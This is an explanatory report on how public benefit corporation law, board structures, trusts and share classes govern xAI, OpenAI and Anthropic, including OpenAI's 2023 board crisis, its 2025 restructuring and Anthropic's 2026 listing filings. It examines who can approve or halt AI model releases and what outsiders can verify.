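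Musk's lawyer seems not to have known about the change and, if so, relied on a label that was a year out of date, despite being able to ask the company. Anyone could have checked the state's records during that year, but filing a document doesn't alert anyone to it. The missing reports may be more discouraging, because Nevada's law apparently required the kind of publication that Delaware leaves optional, and the public still received no reports.

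The advocacy group accused xAI of using public benefit status for publicity and then abandoning it. That may be right, but xAI may also have expected the status to become a burden, since it would have had little reason to give up something that only brought good publicity. xAI hasn't explained its decision.

xAI was a Nevada company, so its case doesn't establish how public benefit corporations work in Delaware. Critics say Nevada's law shields companies from accountability to their shareholders, and xAI was private when it dropped its status. Anthropic is now listed and would have to tell its shareholders about such an amendment, so it couldn't drop its status as quietly.

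### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a much better example of what a PBC can publish. Delaware law would let the company report every two years and only to shareholders, but Anthropic put this report on its website and promises a new one each year. The report also includes a closing commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the statute doesn't require one.

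Anthropic wrote the main part of the report, a 12-page self-assessment headed "Our assessment", and the Trust added a two-page commentary. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so their opinion is more credible than an executive's. But they elect most of the company's directors, so faulting the board for neglecting the public would mean criticising people they chose. Their commentary is also too short to replace an audit.

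The assessment covers five goals:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
2. AI safety is a universal practice with the law behind it.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
5. Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

These five goals are about outcomes in the world, not how Anthropic makes its own decisions. The company could make progress towards all of them whether its chief executive, its board or a regulator had the final say on releasing a model.

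It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had failed. If democracies weaken next year, nobody will be able to work out how much of the decline is Anthropic's fault. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, acknowledges part of this difficulty in her foreword, where she separates results Anthropic controls directly from those that depend on other people and governments. A goal such as "the board reviews every objection to a release beforehand" would be far more modest, but an outsider with access to the records could check whether the company had met it.

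Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and her foreword gives specific evidence. People using Anthropic's model Claude found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, dashboards built with Claude showed that fewer than a third of the roughly 6,000 women whom clinics saw during pregnancy had a health worker with them at the birth.

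Such statements are valuable because the people involved could contradict them if they were false. But they describe what Claude can do and how people have used it, so they are closer to capability disclosure than to governance disclosure. A model that finds 33,000 flaws for defenders could presumably find them for attackers too. To judge the decision to release it, a reader would want to know who weighed the defensive uses against the offensive ones and whether anyone disagreed.

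Anthropic also chooses the evidence, and even a sincere company can choose measures on which it does well. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity" and might not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* describes PBC status as a designation that "requires us to balance" shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the public. That is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that nobody outside the company has to check the balance unless a shareholder with a large enough stake sues.

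If neither Anthropic's certificate nor its bylaws require the promised annual report, the company could also drop it and return to the legal minimum without anyone's consent.

### Do public benefit corporations disclose more?

Anthropic discloses more about its decisions than most of its competitors, but the available ratings can't show whether its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) is part of the reason. When outside groups rated AI companies in July 2025, Anthropic was the only PBC among the leading US developers, because xAI had given up the status and OpenAI didn't convert until October. With only one PBC in the group, nobody can separate the effect of the legal form from the effects of Anthropic's founders, staff and customers. SaferAI published its scores that December, after OpenAI converted, but OpenAI's framework dated from April, before the conversion.

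PBC status and openness may well have a common cause. Founders who worry about AI's dangers are more likely to choose PBC status and to publish safety reports, and they might have published the same reports if they had founded an ordinary company. xAI was a PBC but did not publish such reports. Google and Microsoft, which aren't PBCs, regularly publish accounts of their efforts to develop AI responsibly, as Ortutay notes.

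A better test would compare what OpenAI published before and after it converted. But new state laws and the break-in at Hugging Face both followed within a year, and either could explain a change in what the company discloses.

AI companies can be compared, to some extent, with listed PBCs in other industries. Ortutay's examples include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. Veeva may be the most useful because it listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, so a researcher could compare its reports from before and after the change. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to AI companies, which are far larger and make decisions that could endanger people who are not their customers.

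Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose much more information when it lists on the stock market, partly because securities law requires it and partly because the company will want investors' trust. He thinks this disclosure could do as much as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. If he is right, much of what outsiders learn about Anthropic's governance will come from disclosures required of every listed company, whether or not it is a PBC.

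PBC status could still help if companies used the options Delaware gives them. Heron's developer could amend its certificate to require a public statement every year, checked by an outside body against a standard that covers how the company approves models. The company would then normally need its shareholders' consent to drop the requirement. Its board could also include among its measures the number of releases that went ahead over a reviewer's objection, with the reasons for each.

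## How much is public about who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation sets stricter rules than Delaware requires for a public benefit corporation (PBC). On safety and security, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors, and one of the Foundation's committees can halt a release. The main rules are public, but the documents that define the committee's powers are not, and OpenAI has not published how often the committee has used those powers. The last time OpenAI's directors used their full legal power, in November 2023, they backed down after five days.

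### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) reports that the terms limited investors' earnings to a set multiple of what they put in and placed the company's duty to its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

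The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and no investor could remove them. Some of the nonprofit's governing documents were public, because charities have to register in California, and the form that OpenAI (2017) filed there called for its articles of incorporation and current bylaws. The subsidiary's operating agreement stayed private.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs the crisis mainly from press reports. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. At noon, on a video call without Brockman, the other four told Altman they were dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. Their public explanation was that he had not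 been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, found out only moments beforehand.

The four directors had the legal power to do this. But Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own managers pressed them to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that their duty couldn't be to let the company die. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

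On 19 November the directors appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to run a research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman.

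On 22 November the board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

Among those who forced OpenAI's board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman, only Sutskever had a vote. The employees could all leave at once and Microsoft could hire them, but neither power was in the nonprofit's bylaws.

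### What former insiders said under oath

The directors said little about their reasons at the time. More came out in 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk went to trial. Musk, a co-founder who owns a competitor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

Some of the directors' concerns were about releases. According to press reports cited by Fried and Reiter, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. GPT-4's deployment in India was another warning sign, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

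Murati gave the most specific testimony. OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group separate from the board of directors, reviewed risky releases. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Peters (2026) reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from this review. According to the news site Tokenfeed, she then contacted Kwon, who was general counsel at the time, and made sure the model was reviewed.

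Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the stronger accusation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). An expert witness said that a board couldn't accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, so his testimony isn't evidence that it happened. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, her account contradicts his claim that there was no review.

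Other witnesses questioned Altman's honesty. Toner said he had repeatedly lacked candour, and Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Molo told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy, DW reported. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor.

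Several of these witnesses had an interest in how people see the episode. Toner and Sutskever were defending a decision they had made, and Sutskever and Murati have since founded competitors. Murati's testimony is more persuasive because it doesn't fully support either side. She said Altman had misled her, but that she still wanted him back in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would collapse, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. At least one person therefore signed the employees' letter for reasons other than confidence in Altman.

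The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. His case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati about the review. The public learned of their disagreement more than two years after it happened, and only because a competitor sued. If OpenAI had kept a public decision register, people could have learned at the time that a senior executive had challenged the exemption.

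### The structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and leave it as a large shareholder in a new public benefit corporation. It could do so only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, did not object. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

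The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. Fried and Reiter report that the Foundation owns 26% of the company, Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and current and former employees own 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

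Other shareholders can object only by removing directors. If the holders of two-thirds of their voting power agree, they can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. But the Foundation picks the replacements, so Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite".

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests, but OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to "solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues. It also protects them from liability for doing so. An investor who lost money because the board held back Heron for safety reasons would therefore have little chance of winning a lawsuit.

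This is a strong rule, but it leaves two questions open. The first is what counts as a safety issue. The attorneys general define the term to include every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. A decision that never reaches the committee might still count, but someone would have to argue that it does.

The second is what the mission requires. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, "benefits all of humanity". A director who sincerely believed that humanity would gain from Heron's early release could vote for it and comply with the rule. OpenAI's earlier mission statement included the word "safe". Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he didn't think the change was very consequential, because the attorneys general still require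 the Foundation to focus on safety.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains the most detailed public list of commitments. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises a similar set. These matter most for decisions about models:

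- The Foundation appoints every PBC director, and can remove them, for as long as it holds the Class N shares.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and has "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions.
- The committee can halt a release even if the model falls below the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot be a PBC director, but can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees and receives the directors' information.
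- OpenAI must warn California before any material change to the committee's authority.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction in its Class N rights.
- The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission.

Some of the terms are weaker than they appear. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and with them its control. The required notice would give California time to go to court, but OpenAI doesn't need the state's consent. People who serve on both boards must take annual training on putting the mission first, and the PBC's own compliance officer helps provide it.

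The annual report goes further than Delaware's law for PBCs, which requires a report only every two years and only to shareholders. But OpenAI could use it to describe progress towards its mission without mentioning whether the committee had ever stopped anything. The only other document that the memorandum requires the PBC to publish is the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles.

California can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both states conditioned their decision not to object on OpenAI keeping its commitments, and both reserved the right to go to court. The memorandum binds only the state and OpenAI, so a customer, an employee or a citizen has no obvious way to enforce it.

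It is unclear whether two attorneys general can supervise such a company. Before the change, Frazier argued that states probably lack the capacity for questions this large, and preferred a federal charter for AI developers. The two states did force OpenAI to drop its original plan, which is good evidence that they can be effective. But OpenAI needed their agreement then, whereas now they would have to notice a breach and decide to sue.

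The memorandum gives California some ways to monitor OpenAI. Members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The state can also hire experts to review major transactions and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish what happens at the meetings.

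The table shows which of the main documents outsiders can read.

| Document | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC's certificate of incorporation | The mission, the safety rule and the Class N shares | Anyone |
| California's memorandum | The commitments to California | Anyone |
| Delaware's Statement of No Objection | The commitments to Delaware | Anyone |
| The nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024 | The committee's authority | The public has only the passage quoted in California's memorandum |
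| The contract between the Foundation and the PBC | The committee's approval right | California's attorney general receives a copy |
| The committee's minutes and decisions | What the committee has done | OpenAI has not published them |

All the information missing from the table is about the committee. The number of votes needed to stop a model is not public, although the number needed to remove a director is.

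### What is known about the committee

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). After a 90-day review, OpenAI adopted a recommendation to make the oversight independent. The board's resolution that September gave the committee its current authority. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

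The public documents differ on when the committee acts. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership decides on a release and the board can reverse the decision. The memorandum's phrase "effective approval right" sounds stronger, as if the committee had to consent before a release. But the memorandum also describes the right as "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI hasn't published what that practice was.

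Heron can't be released until the committee meets if the committee must approve releases, but customers may already be using it by then if the committee can only object.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It also reported that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, and that OpenAI hadn't answered questions about his position. OpenAI delayed Astra in August, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee ordered the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards. They also don't know how often the committee meets, whether it has ever blocked a release, or whether it reviews models that OpenAI only uses internally.

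Critics of the restructuring have noticed the same gap. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to stop OpenAI's original plan, wrote in September that the committee "supposedly" has an approval right. It called the restructuring a major loss for the public, but said it was good that the nonprofit had kept this responsibility.

The committee's independence from the company is easier to check. When the new structure began, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the PBC's board, so any other director on the committee was reviewing a company they also helped run. They would be well informed and might still be good reviewers, but a director who had supported Heron's budget and launch plans on the PBC's board might find it hard to stop Heron a month later on the committee.

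OpenAI promised to reduce this overlap within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, would join its board and the committee. He attends the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment fits Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the PBC's board. California's condition refers to "at least one current" director besides Kolter, which could mean someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025. In that case, Christiano wouldn't count.

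In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these numbers are his own beliefs and don't come from a precise model. The choice of someone so unusually frank suggests that the board wanted more than agreement. Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has so far given outsiders very little of either to judge.

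The committee also depends on what staff are willing to tell it. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press and said they had tried to follow the company's rules as they stood at the time.

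OpenAI disputes this account and says it dismissed the researchers over a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Outsiders can't judge who is right without the evidence. They also don't know whether the committee heard about the dismissals in advance or has investigated the warning.

### Could 2023 happen again?

Fried and Reiter think it could. They use "guardians" to mean people whom investors didn't appoint and who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies where the mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

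When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. These directors chose their own successors. In July 2021 they announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

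They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly destroyed the company's value, apparently in part because they worried about safety. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later went elsewhere.

Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 structure leaves this risk in place. The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors, and investors still can't replace them. The legal duties of a PBC's directors add little protection for investors, because the directors must ignore profit on safety matters and may give it little weight on everything else. Fried told Gioino that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He doesn't expect the present directors to do anything drastic, but he thinks a structure has to work for decades,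 under directors who are not yet known.

The argument is strongest as a description of the legal rules. But "constrained" here means answerable to investors, and many people who worry about AI would be glad that investors can't overrule the committee. The new structure also adds another kind of supervision, which Fried and Reiter acknowledge: the attorneys general may intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission. That wouldn't reassure investors, because it pushes the directors towards the mission.

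Fried and Reiter's claim that OpenAI's 2023 directors damaged safety is harder to establish. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had done nothing, and researchers might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other reasons for dismissing Altman, and that three companies are a small sample. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

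Many critics worry instead that the Foundation will do too little. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said that the two boards are virtually identical and that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Weissman's claim goes a little too far, because the nonprofit's board was surely trying to impose its values when it dismissed Altman as chief executive in 2023. But that attempt failed, so it barely weakens his criticism.

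A more hopeful view is that the attorneys general preserved a valuable part of the nonprofit's control. An interview with Tyler Whitmer in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* emphasises that the original plan would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder that made grants. Instead, the Foundation appoints the PBC's directors, and its mission takes legal precedence on safety. OpenAI calls this arrangement the industry's strongest form of mission-focused governance.

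The committee may also be able to use its power with less danger than the board faced in 2023, when the directors used their most drastic power and gave a one-sentence reason. If the committee delayed Heron by three weeks and explained which tests the company still had to finish, employees would have much less cause to leave together. The company could survive several such delays, and people would gradually come to expect them.

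This only helps if the committee will use its power. Employees and investors can still threaten to leave if it stops something they care about enough, and no clause in the certificate can prevent that. If the committee had already delayed some releases without provoking such threats, outsiders would have good reason to think the new structure worked better than the old one. A count of those delays, with a sentence on each, would therefore be among the most useful evidence OpenAI could publish.

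### What a listing could add

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator, a first step towards selling shares to the public. It explained that "we expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It hadn't decided when to list and said that "it may be a while". No public version of the filing seems to have appeared by early December, so readers don't yet have a prospectus or the documents attached to it.

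A public filing could fill some of the gaps, because OpenAI would have to attach the PBC's bylaws and its material contracts. The contract that gives the committee its approval right seems likely to count as material, since investors would want to know who can stop the company's main product. The filing probably wouldn't include the committee's minutes or a list of its decisions.

A listing could also put pressure on OpenAI to change its structure. Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. Changing the memorandum would require California's written consent, which would give the state leverage again. But the memorandum doesn't require either side to tell the public that they are negotiating.

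## What did Anthropic's stock market listing reveal about its governance?

The filings for Anthropic's listing revealed who elects its directors, but much less about who can stop a model's release. They also made the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust public for the first time. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and seven co-founders control almost every other shareholder vote. The trustees have no authority over daily management, so they don't normally approve models.

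Anthropic filed the first public version of its prospectus, the S-1, on 26 October 2026 and the final version in November, when it sold its shares. The main voting rules were the same in both.

### What outsiders knew before the filing

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. For three years the main public description came from the company's outside lawyers, writing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They explained that it is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trust's special shares let it elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

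The lawyers also described three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees, and the required majority would grow over time. The lawyers called this last route a failsafe that protected shareholders, but they didn't say how large the majority had to be.

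On 7 October 2026, loops used Anthropic's certificate of incorporation to work out who controlled the board. The trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the vacant seat.

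The certificate also referred to a "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently signed. Outsiders could not read it, so they could not tell whether it obliged the trust to appoint particular people. loops asked Anthropic to publish both this document and the trust agreement, and guessed that the listing might lead to their release.

Journalists had learned some of the details before the filing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders a special class of shares. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, called the trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions.

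### Five classes of shares

The S-1 divides Anthropic's common stock into five classes, and most of them exist to separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
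| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects four of the seven directors | No |

Issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1%. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, which would ordinarily reduce their votes. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the co-founders would keep their say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their shares.

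Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because a separate trust elects most of its board.

The filing also established which seven people count as founders for voting purposes: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann isn't among them, although Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

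### A vote on a shareholder proposal

If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish a register of its release decisions, the founders' company could defeat the proposal alone, because it holds 50.1% of the vote and Class A shareholders hold 49.9%. Support from holders of 90% of the Class A shares would amount to about 45% of the total vote.

Four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If the founders can't form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A holders, and the pension fund would win with 90%. This can only happen if a founder abstains or leaves, because when all seven vote yes or no, one side has at least four votes.

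Outsiders don't control all of the 49.9% either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the documents attached to the S-1 that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares. Anthropic itself warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

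The same general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so for now the founders choose them.

### Replacing a director chosen by the trust

If the pension fund wanted to remove a trust-elected director who kept arguing for delays, neither the fund nor the founders' Class F share would have a vote. Only the trust can ordinarily remove the director and elect a successor. The trust has five positions, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. Its trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which lists a bot as a co-author. If they also decide by majority how to use the Class T share, three trustees could replace the director.

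For one of the four seats, the trust's choice needs additional approval. Zinner and Sharma (2026) mention this requirement in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* but don't say who gives the approval. It probably comes from employees, whose Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters. Popular AI (2026) calls these matters "specified protections" in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

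This approval covers only one seat in seven, but it can decide whether the trust has a majority, because the trust can fill three seats alone and needs the fourth. If whoever holds the approval right refused every candidate, the board could end up divided three to three, as it was in early October. Employees could use the right to keep out a careless director if they wanted a cautious board, or to keep out a cautious one if they were worried about the value of their shares.

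### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in their joint company, out of seven, has been below three for 90 days. Those still in it would then lose their special vote, and Class A holders would elect the three remaining directors.

Investors still wouldn't gain control quickly. The board would be split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?*. This arrangement was once a common defense against hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect every director annually.

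The trust's right to elect a majority of the board has no end date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards. According to the filing, if the trust lost its Class T share to somebody who wasn't bound by the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit.

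### Why Anthropic built it this way

Anthropic says it wanted directors to have the right accountability and incentives "at key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. Another reason, according to the 2023 description, was that the founders thought law and custom didn't yet restrain AI companies the way they restrain makers of other powerful technologies.

In its S-1, Anthropic justifies the founders' vote on the grounds that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, and their vote does protect the company from investors who want it to take more risks, but not if the founders themselves want to take those risks. In that case, only the trust could replace most of the board.

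Much therefore depends on the five trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier calls relying on them "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trust's independence.

The trust's membership has also changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but he was not among the four members in October. Those were Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, who joined in June; the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation; and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist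 Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment five days before the filing.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports that description. They might still choose excellent directors, but if executives told them a model was safe, they would need someone else's help to judge the claim.

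### From the trust to a release

The S-1 states that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out. They influence the company by giving advice and choosing directors. The directors supervise the executives, who decide what to build and release.

Suppose Anthropic had built Heron, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approved the release while all the trustees thought it reckless. The trustees could object and, if nobody listened, replace the directors they had elected. The new majority could then dismiss the chief executive or order him to withdraw Heron, but customers might already be using it by the time the new directors first met. Replacing the directors would also be drastic, and employees could threaten to quit, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

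The check that Anthropic says the trust provides "on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" is therefore mostly indirect and slow. The exception is a Responsible Scaling Policy rule requiring the trust's approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' behaviour. Otherwise, the trust probably influences a disputed release mainly by electing directors, years beforehand, who will ask difficult questions about it.

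The filing describes how Anthropic might hold back a model. Sharma reports that before each release, an internal team called the Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help attackers break into computer systems. Anthropic decides case by case, and these assessments may lead it to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

The prospectus passage on possible delays doesn't identify who would decide on them. The introductory text of Sharma's article claims that the filing "shows who can pause a release", but the article takes the names of the decision-makers from the Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document. Frazier had not seen any explicit instruction in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions, and this reading seems right. An investor who read the passage in October could have foreseen the pause on new advanced models that Dario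 Amodei announced on 30 November, but wouldn't have learned from it who had to agree to the pause or who could end it.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of models. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust elected both, so the committee is more independent of the founders than the full board is. But the documents that Rijo lists as attached to the S-1 don't include a charter for the committee, and outsiders don't know whether it can block a model. They know more about the powers of OpenAI's safety committee, because California's attorney general insisted that some of them be put in writing.

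The trust is also linked to management through the nominating and governance committee. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the requirement that this committee be independent. Anthropic uses the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee. Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. This requirement does not let the committee veto an appointment, but it gives a senior executive advance notice of who will help choose her supervisors.

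### Which agreements are now public?

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the S-1, including the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders. This met half of loops's request within three weeks, though Anthropic presumably filed them because it was selling shares. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but nothing titled "Voting Agreement". Private companies' voting agreements often end when the company lists, so the old one may no longer apply. The list doesn't show whether the old agreement ever limited the trust's choice of directors.

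The trust agreement gave the first figures on who can enforce the trust's terms. To sue, an outside shareholder or group of shareholders must hold at least 10% of the voting power of a defined set of shares for an uninterrupted year and stay above 10% until the lawsuit ends. The calculation leaves out the trustees' shares and the founders' Class F share.

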